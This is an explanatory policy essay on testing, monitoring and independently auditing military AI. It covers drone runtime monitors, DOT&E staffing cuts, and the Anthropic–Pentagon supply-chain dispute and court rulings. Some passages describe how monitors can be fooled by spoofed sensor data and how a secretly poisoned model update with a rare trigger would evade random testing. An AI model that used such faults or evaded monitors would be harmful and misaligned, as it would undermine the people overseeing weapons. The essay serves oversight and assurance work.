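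US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that works similarly. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out, a computer takes over and pulls it up.

For the Army's drone, one limit might be the edge of the area in which the commander has allowed attacks. Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres a second and needs 110 metres to turn away. If the monitor takes a second to react and the drone's position could be wrong by 15 metres, the backup must take over at least

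25 × 1 + 110 + 15 = 150 metres

before the edge. A smaller margin could let the drone escape. A larger one would keep it away from targets it was allowed to attack, and crews might be tempted to switch off a monitor that interrupted too often.

Using a monitor fits the directive's requirement that a weapon stop or get an operator's input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. The monitor also makes updates less risky, because it can stay the same when the AI changes.

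But the monitor cannot check the drone's most important judgement, which is whether a target is a tank or an ambulance. If a simple program that engineers could fully verify were able to tell them apart, the Army would not need the AI. The monitor can confirm that the drone is in the right place at the right time and refuse an attack when the AI reports low confidence, but it cannot catch a mistake the AI makes with high confidence inside the permitted area. It also depends on its own sensors, so an enemy who feeds the drone a false position may fool both the AI and the monitor.

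The backup also needs a safe action to take. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a drone that stops over enemy territory may be captured, and one that turns back with a live warhead could endanger its own side.

### Faster testing or less of it

In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable version, up from about ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. The Pentagon wants new weapons much sooner than that. Recognition software could go through dozens of versions in 12 years.

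GAO believes that tests mostly expose plans that were unrealistic from the start, although programmes often blame delays on the problems that tests reveal. Its December 2025 report compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product, and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for urgent purchases and for software included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left them out.

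GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The report covers weapons in general, but early and repeated tests seem especially useful for AI. Testers who join before the contractor collects its images can ask for pictures of tanks in snow, instead of joining two years later, when they can only report that the software fails in snow.

In November 2025 the secretary of defense ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, streamline requirements and reduce oversight of testing. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the order. Some of these changes may save time by preventing two offices from repeating the same test. But GAO wanted testers to have more influence at the start of a project, which less oversight would not give them. The department may also be short of staff for the work. Its office for the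 responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Britain and NATO

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review the drone. Part 1 of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, so it would also apply to the unarmed scout that the American directive does not cover. It makes senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their organisations and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. In the United States, the senior review depends mainly on whether a weapon is autonomous. The British approach is better suited to software that can do serious harm while a person still formally makes the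 decision, although it relies on teams to judge the risks of their own projects honestly.

NATO set up a review board for data and AI in 2022, and in early 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 also calls for shared testing arrangements. A common standard could save allies from repeating each other's tests and help them trust software that another country has approved. Each member state would still decide which weapons its own forces may use.

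### Which rules apply now

The documents differ a good deal in how binding they are.

| Document | Date | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Binding on the Pentagon, with an update due |
| US law-of-war directive (2311.01) | July 2020 | Binding on the Pentagon |
| US guidebook on testing autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | 1977 | Binding on states that have joined the protocol |
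| JSP 936, Part 1 | November 2024 | Binding within British defence |
| NATO's revised AI strategy | July 2024 | A shared policy that members carry out themselves |

The American directive is the most likely to change soon. On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days (until 3 September) to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. No update seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security by early October, but agencies may keep some of them classified.

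Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in June to ask how the new version of the autonomous weapons policy would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

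Congress could put some of the rules into law, and a defense secretary could not then change them alone. A Senate committee has approved fairly detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The association considered it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules.

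## Who can check military AI independently

Almost everyone who would check an Army drone works for the department that wants to use it. The soldiers who test it, the lawyers who review it and the officials who approve it all answer to the secretary of defense, and the contractor wants to sell it. If the drone's software kept mistaking ambulances for trucks and the Pentagon fielded it anyway, Congress would need someone independent of both the Pentagon and the contractor to discover the problem.

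### Degrees of independence

A body that checks a weapon can be independent of the programme office that buys it, the commanders who will use it, the defence ministry, or the whole state. The more independent the body is, the fewer sources of pressure it faces, but the less access it usually gets. Army testers might fly a drone every day for a month, while an ally might get only a briefing.

| Checking body | Independent of | Who could still interfere |
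| --- | --- | --- |
| The Army's own operational testers | The programme office | Army leaders, who control their budgets and careers |
| Contractors with security clearances | The programme office, if someone else hires them | Whoever hires them, and the ministry, which can withdraw clearances |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | The programme office and the armed services | The secretary of defense |
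| Federally funded research centres | The programme office and the armed services | The ministry, which pays them and supplies their data |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | The programme office, the services and, in part, the ministry | The president and, for some subjects, the secretary |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The ministry and the rest of the executive branch | Congress, which funds it, and agencies that withhold records |
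| Parliamentary committees | The ministry | The governing party |
| Allied testers | The state | The state that owns the weapon, which decides what they see |

Federally funded research centres are nonprofits that work mainly for government. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so its analysts see far more than most outsiders. But the Pentagon can stop their work, as it did for a time in 2025. It can also choose the questions, as it did when it set the terms for a review of its test oversight offices by the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the department.

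The inspector general has more legal protection. The secretary can block an audit that touches on subjects such as intelligence or operational plans, but Congress must then be told. The president can dismiss the inspector general, and President Trump did so in January 2025, when he also dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general.

GAO is harder to pressure because its head serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can end early. GAO works mostly from records and interviews and does not test weapons, so its assessment of an AI system depends on tests that someone else ran.

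A parliamentary committee can cut a weapon's funding, which no auditor can do. But its members may know little about AI, and some may represent the towns where the weapon is built. A governing party with a majority can also block an awkward inquiry. In Germany, though, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can force it to investigate.

Allied testers are the only people in the table who work for another state. Agreements already let allies use each other's test ranges, so British testers could try the drone in British weather. But if Britain planned to buy the drone, it would be a second party. Even if it didn't, it might be reluctant to embarrass the United States.

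### What DOT&E does

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services run most operational tests, but DOT&E approves the plans, observes many of the tests and writes its own evaluation. It reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, so the secretary cannot easily suppress its findings.

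DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. The office judged the testing of 16 systems adequate, of six partly adequate and of four inadequate. It could judge the operational effectiveness of only 11 systems, and found four of them (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a decline, because a result this poor would occur by chance about one year in five even if the true rate were still 53%.

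The lack of data is more worrying. In ten of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E could not make a full assessment because early testing and fielding had produced too little evidence. One system in the report, the Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone, was flying with several software versions that had never gone through operational testing. DOT&E wrote that the drone's effectiveness in its main mission of intercepting signals "remains unknown". If engineers retrain a weapon's AI every month, that weapon could easily end up in the same position.

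The report's opening chapters mostly present AI as something testers are not yet equipped for. One of them, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, calls for experts in software integration and data analytics, whom testers need to measure the performance and risk of AI systems. It also recommends simulated test ranges for autonomous systems. Elsewhere in the report, DOT&E argues that wider use of AI makes it more important to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. DOT&E also completed a study for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive in combat.

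DOT&E has a small conflict of interest. It manages a programme that is developing machine learning to identify incoming missiles and decide which to jam first. If that software goes into an aircraft on DOT&E's oversight list, the office will have to evaluate something it helped create.

### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a higher GAO count of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's breakdown by unit starts from 89.

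| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By any of these counts, the office lost more than 60% of its civilian staff, though it had regained some posts by January. The land unit, which has recovered least, would presumably be responsible for the Army's drone.

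DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes, with 173 on its list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. Some removals were harmless because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme or merged it with another, but others came off because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. By the table's figures, there were about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the staff cut and, with the shorter list, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January. Workload per person has therefore moved closer to its earlier level than staffing has, partly because DOT&E no longer oversees the programmes it removed.

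Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also had less space for reading classified material securely. The order stopped IDA's support, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. It also abolished the senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped DOT&E deal with generals and admirals on more equal terms.

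DOT&E oversees especially few programs on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. If the Army bought its drone this way, DOT&E might never review it.

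### Faster fielding or a lost "honest broker"

Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found functions in the office that were redundant or not required by law, and he thought they slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, about 0.1% of what the Pentagon requested for research and procurement in fiscal 2025, so the argument for the cut is mostly about speed. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

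Some former senior defence officials accept that the cut could speed up fielding but fear the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and release any analysis behind them. Congress had required a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but DOT&E missed the deadline and had still not sent it by May 2026, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports.

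*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the cut to DOT&E's staff was partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. If they are right, the Pentagon removed most of its auditor's staff partly because of what the auditor planned to examine. The public evidence does not settle this, but the secretary had the power to make the cut for that reason. In one respect DOT&E is less protected than METR is at Anthropic, because Anthropic can end METR's access but cannot dismiss its staff.

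Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Warren and Norcross believe the Pentagon is not complying.

### Removed reports and a renamed AI office

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a "proactive" step to strengthen operational security. In mid-August POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and secrecy, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files. It has put copies on its own site. The security reason is weak because the reports were unclassified and had been public for years. Federal law requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and another law requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress online.

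The Pentagon's AI office has also become harder to track. In November 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office's job as "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". The office also supports the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations.

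Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the website of the Defense Department's frontier AI office now names only its top two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. An auditor or a committee needs to know whom to question when something goes wrong, even though the new name changes no law and new offices often reorganise.

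The office has done useful work on assurance, including most of the framework by Kapusta and colleagues. But its main task is to spread AI through the armed forces, so it shouldn't count as an independent check on the results.

### Why outsiders should audit military AI

An unreliable weapon endangers the side that uses it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an incoming missile, and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. This danger gives armed forces a reason to test their weapons properly without outside help, but the incentive is weakened because the people harmed by a bad weapon are seldom the people who buy it. A programme manager under pressure to deliver a drone on time may have moved to another job before it is first used in combat.

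Legality also depends on evidence, and legal reviewers usually get the drone's error rates from people who want the project to succeed. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for rigorous methods of assuring that military AI complies with technical best practice and American policy. This is a good reason to have someone check the lawyers' evidence, but a weaker reason to use an auditor outside the state, because Article 36 requires each state to satisfy only itself that a weapon is lawful. An ally that fights alongside the drone might reasonably want more assurance than Article 36 requires.

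Secrecy can hide a system's failures as well as its strengths. Officials who classify a test result may be protecting soldiers or their own reputations, and outsiders cannot tell which. An auditor who has seen the result can tell, which is probably the strongest reason to have one whom the ministry does not control. Such an auditor need not publish everything.

### Secrecy, speed and command

Secrecy is a serious objection to independent audits, but mostly to publishing them. If an auditor publicly reported that a drone misses tanks under wet camouflage nets, enemy tank crews would start using such nets. Even facts that are harmless on their own might help an enemy who combined them. Armed forces already share such secrets with thousands of contractors, so a few auditors would add little to the risk.

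The objection that audits take too long is stronger in wartime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone would save ten soldiers a month if it works, but there is a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault that would kill 60 people before crews noticed. A three-month audit would find four in five such faults. Holding the drone back for the audit in wartime would lose 0.8 × 30 = 24 lives on average and save 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6, so the Army should not wait. If the chance of a fault were 50%, waiting would lose 15 lives and save 24. In peacetime the delay would lose few lives, though it might weaken deterrence. An audit can often run while a few units try out the drone, which avoids most of the delay.

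Commanders might also object, with good reason, to giving auditors a veto, because commanders are responsible for what their weapons do and auditors would be making decisions without bearing the consequences. But commanders should still see the auditors' findings, since they can hardly take responsibility for a risk that nobody has told them about. DOT&E already works roughly this way, since it can reject a test plan but other officials decide whether to buy the weapon.

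### Cleared auditors

The most direct solution is to give security clearances to technical auditors who work for the legislature. GAO could hire perhaps ten engineers, let them choose which AI systems to examine, and send their classified reports to the armed services committees.

Auditors could check the Army's claims about a drone without repeating every flight. If the Army claimed that the drone's software misses 5% of tanks, the auditors could run it on 500 images of tanks that neither the Army nor the contractor had seen. If the claim were true, they should expect about 25 misses. If they counted 40, the claim would almost certainly be wrong for those conditions, because that many misses would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the images are varied and typical of where the drone will fly, so the auditors would need access to video from the field.

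The ministry could obstruct the auditors by delaying their security clearances or revoking one after a harsh report. Congress could require the ministry to explain each delay or revocation in writing and let an outside panel hear appeals. The auditors would also need protection from Congress itself, since a committee majority might prefer that they not examine a popular project.

Testing less secret systems requires fewer precautions. In a pilot that ended by January 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested language models for summarising patients' notes and running a medical chatbot in the armed forces. The Pentagon announced that the testers had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). Much military AI handles medicine, logistics or paperwork, and outside testers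 could examine it with little danger to operations.

### Public summaries

Auditors could publish how they tested a weapon and keep the results secret. The public would learn who ran the tests, how many trials there were and whether anyone played the enemy. Even this can reveal too much, because an enemy who read that all 29 of a drone's test flights took place over desert would have reason to hide in a forest.

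DOT&E has often published a broad verdict and kept the details classified. Its fiscal 2025 report describes a new radar jammer as at least as effective as the old one against the threats tested, but not reliable enough for operational missions. DOT&E can thus inform Congress and taxpayers that the jammer needs work without revealing to an enemy which radars it can defeat. A verdict like this is more useful than a description of method alone, so auditors should publish only the method as a last resort, for the most sensitive weapons. For those, they could also combine the results for many systems into one figure, such as the share of AI weapons whose tests were adequate.

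### Audits of process

An auditor can also check whether the ministry followed its own rules without measuring how well the weapon performs. For the drone, the auditor might ask:

- Did the legal review come before the purchase, and did the lawyers see the final error rates?
- Did the testers keep some of their images secret from the contractor?
- Did anyone compare the latest software with the version that officials approved?
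- If the drone skipped the senior review for autonomous weapons, who wrote down the reason?

GAO already audits whether programmes follow required processes, and its findings are much less sensitive than details such as the distance at which a drone can recognise a tank. But a process audit has the same weakness as a certificate for managing AI, because the Army could follow every rule and still field a drone that fails in snow. It makes sense to audit the process for all AI weapons and have engineers with security clearances test a random few, so that every programme office knows its error rates might be checked.

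## Commercial AI models in military use

The Army can set the requirements for its drone software and test it from the start. It has much less influence over a general-purpose language model, which a company has usually built for office workers and programmers before any soldier uses it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. When the military buys a model whose public version has already passed an audit, much of that audit won't apply.

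### Why a civilian audit does not carry over

The military version of a commercial model may lack the safeguards that the auditor tested. The public version of Claude has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The same audit result can be good for the public and bad for the armed forces. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents passes a civilian audit but is useless to a military laboratory developing protection against them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts.

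A civilian auditor might test how well a model summarizes news articles, while military users work with terse, heavily abbreviated reports, some of which come from sources whom the enemy is deceiving. A mistake that would waste an hour in an office could kill people if it affects the choice of a target.

Outsiders also struggle to gain access to the sites where the military uses the model. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. An auditor that applied in December 2026 and waited as long would be cleared around June 2028, when the model it meant to examine would probably be obsolete.

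Among the findings of a commercial audit, those about the developer apply best to military use. An auditor's checks on how well a company guards its model weights and who can change its training data are useful to a defence ministry, which would find it hard to make these checks itself. But the auditor must have covered the training of the military version as well as the public one.

### A model that summarises intelligence reports

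Suppose a staff that recommends targets for air strikes uses a commercial model to summarize intelligence reports. The model runs inside a larger system built by another company, the integrator. Palantir, for example, makes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In this hypothetical case, one intelligence report says that a warehouse probably holds rockets and that, according to one source, families are sheltering in the basement. The model's summary mentions the rockets but omits the families.

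| Claim | Who can check it | What they probably cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, as delivered, rarely drops or invents important facts | The developer and its auditor | The classified reports |
| The system gives the model the right reports and links each summary to its source | The integrator | How the developer trained the model, and how staff behave under pressure |
| Staff notice mistakes before they recommend a target | The military | Why the model makes those mistakes |
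| Staff use the model only as the contract allows | The military | Nothing, but it has little reason to report its own breaches |

Some claims are not tested by any of the three organisations. Suppose the developer tested full-page summaries and found that they almost never left out a warning. The integrator then told the model to use no more than 60 words, so that each summary would fit beside a map, and checked that the summaries stayed within the limit. The staff looked for false statements in the summaries and found none. All three did their own checks properly, but nobody tested whether the 60-word summaries still included warnings about civilians.

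The military is best placed to fill this gap because only it can see the whole system in use. It could plant 100 reports containing warnings about civilians among the staff's normal work, then compare staff who read the full reports with staff who use the model's summaries. Suppose staff who read the full reports notice 88 of the warnings, while the summaries include 97 and staff who use them notice 92. These staff must have overlooked at least five warnings that were on the screen. The integrator might fix this by showing warnings in a separate box.

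These numbers would not prove that the model helps, since a difference between 88 and 92 could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the testers would need about 880 planted reports for each way of working. They would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer supplied a new model or the integrator changed its instructions.

### The Pentagon's request for an evaluation system

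In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a system that could do some of this testing by assessing new models as companies release them. The system must also measure whether people working with AI achieve better results than either achieves alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The staff and model in the example would fail that standard, because the staff noticed fewer warnings than the model had kept.

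The request also calls for "vendor-agnostic" tests against criteria that the government sets, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon could use such tests to compare suppliers fairly and replace one without designing new tests. Executive Gov reports that the project is called Mystic Depot and that the deadline for responses was 24 March, less than two weeks after the press reported the request.

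The project would be second-party testing. According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026), the Pentagon set up the unit's forerunner to encourage Silicon Valley companies to bid for defence work. An office whose purpose is to bring in commercial technology may be reluctant to find reasons to reject it.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is more independent of the Pentagon. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Experts from other parts of the government may take part in the tests. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, says developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none.

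These agreements avoid the clearance problem, but they mainly concern a model's abilities and its risks to national security, such as whether it could help an attacker. A targeting staff would not learn from them whether a 60-word summary keeps the warning about families in the basement.

### Limits that Anthropic could not check

Tests can measure what a model is able to do, but a supplier may also want to know how the armed forces use it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

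The Pentagon objected to a company having a say in military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander could hardly accept that arrangement during an operation.

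Anthropic could not verify that the Pentagon was respecting either ban. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see the Pentagon's prompts. It could ask questions, and it reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). But Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question.

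An auditor with a security clearance could check such limits without giving the supplier a veto. If Claude Gov's risk scores pick up the banned uses, the auditor could read a sample of high-scoring prompts some weeks later and tell both sides only whether any had broken the contract. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as mass surveillance. The auditor would miss any work that a unit kept off the monitored system.

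### The supplier's power as a security risk

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the formal designations in early March under two laws. Its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

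Michael argued that a company able to change a model's weights and built-in limits could disable it or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this in the California case. The government's lawyers then focused on the risk that Anthropic might supply a secretly "poisoned" new version.

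This second argument is stronger. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version without Anthropic's supervision, but such tests are bad at finding rare, deliberate faults. If a fault appeared on one prompt in 100,000, then 3,000 random test prompts would have only about a 3% chance of triggering it, and a saboteur could make the trigger even rarer.

But the Pentagon would face this risk with any supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. A supplier that openly opposes some uses has a clearer motive to interfere with them. Even so, excluding Anthropic does not show that its replacement's models are free of hidden faults. Auditors who inspect training records would be more likely to find such faults at any supplier,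 though they might still miss them.

### The August and September rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the older of the two laws. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no basis to suspect that Anthropic would do so. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

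Lin also faulted the risk assessment, as any auditor would. The Pentagon's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael said reorganisations had given his office the job. The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

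On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that the majority read as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working properly. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot use the old versions for ever. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

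Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings can stand together. The 2018-law designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive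 in three major cases since 2018.

An armed force needs to be able to drop a supplier it distrusts without first proving sabotage. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could already do this under ordinary purchasing rules. The government replied that those rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

The appeals ruling could also make assurance harder. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what makes them a risk. An uncertain supplier might say less about what its model does badly. Buyers need such warnings, such as Amodei's doubts about Claude in autonomous warfare.

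### Audit terms in defence contracts

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying frontier AI, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. Cost should not be a serious obstacle for large contracts. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit each year would cost about 1% of the maximum annual payment.

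For the model that summarises intelligence reports, the contracts could require:

- the developer to show an auditor with a security clearance how it trained the military version
- the developer to keep the old version available until the military has tested the new one
- the integrator to keep logs and report every change to the model's instructions, such as a new word limit
- both companies to answer the auditor's findings in writing by a fixed date

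If a supplier broke these terms, the ministry could withhold payment, reject the new version or cancel the contract. Most evaluators who publish findings about frontier models have no such power. The terms might also have eased the dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon would have had some evidence about the risk of a poisoned update.

A ministry has less bargaining power over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere and can refuse the work. If several ministries or allies asked for the same audit, the developer would lose more business by refusing and would spend little extra to comply.

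Contracts limit the buyer much less effectively than the supplier. The ministry will not penalise itself for misusing a model, and a supplier that complains may lose the business. The ministry can also change the terms it offers. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The order shows that procurement is powerful, but also that one official can easily use it against a supplier's limits. Congress could set legal limits on military use and have auditors with security clearances check compliance.
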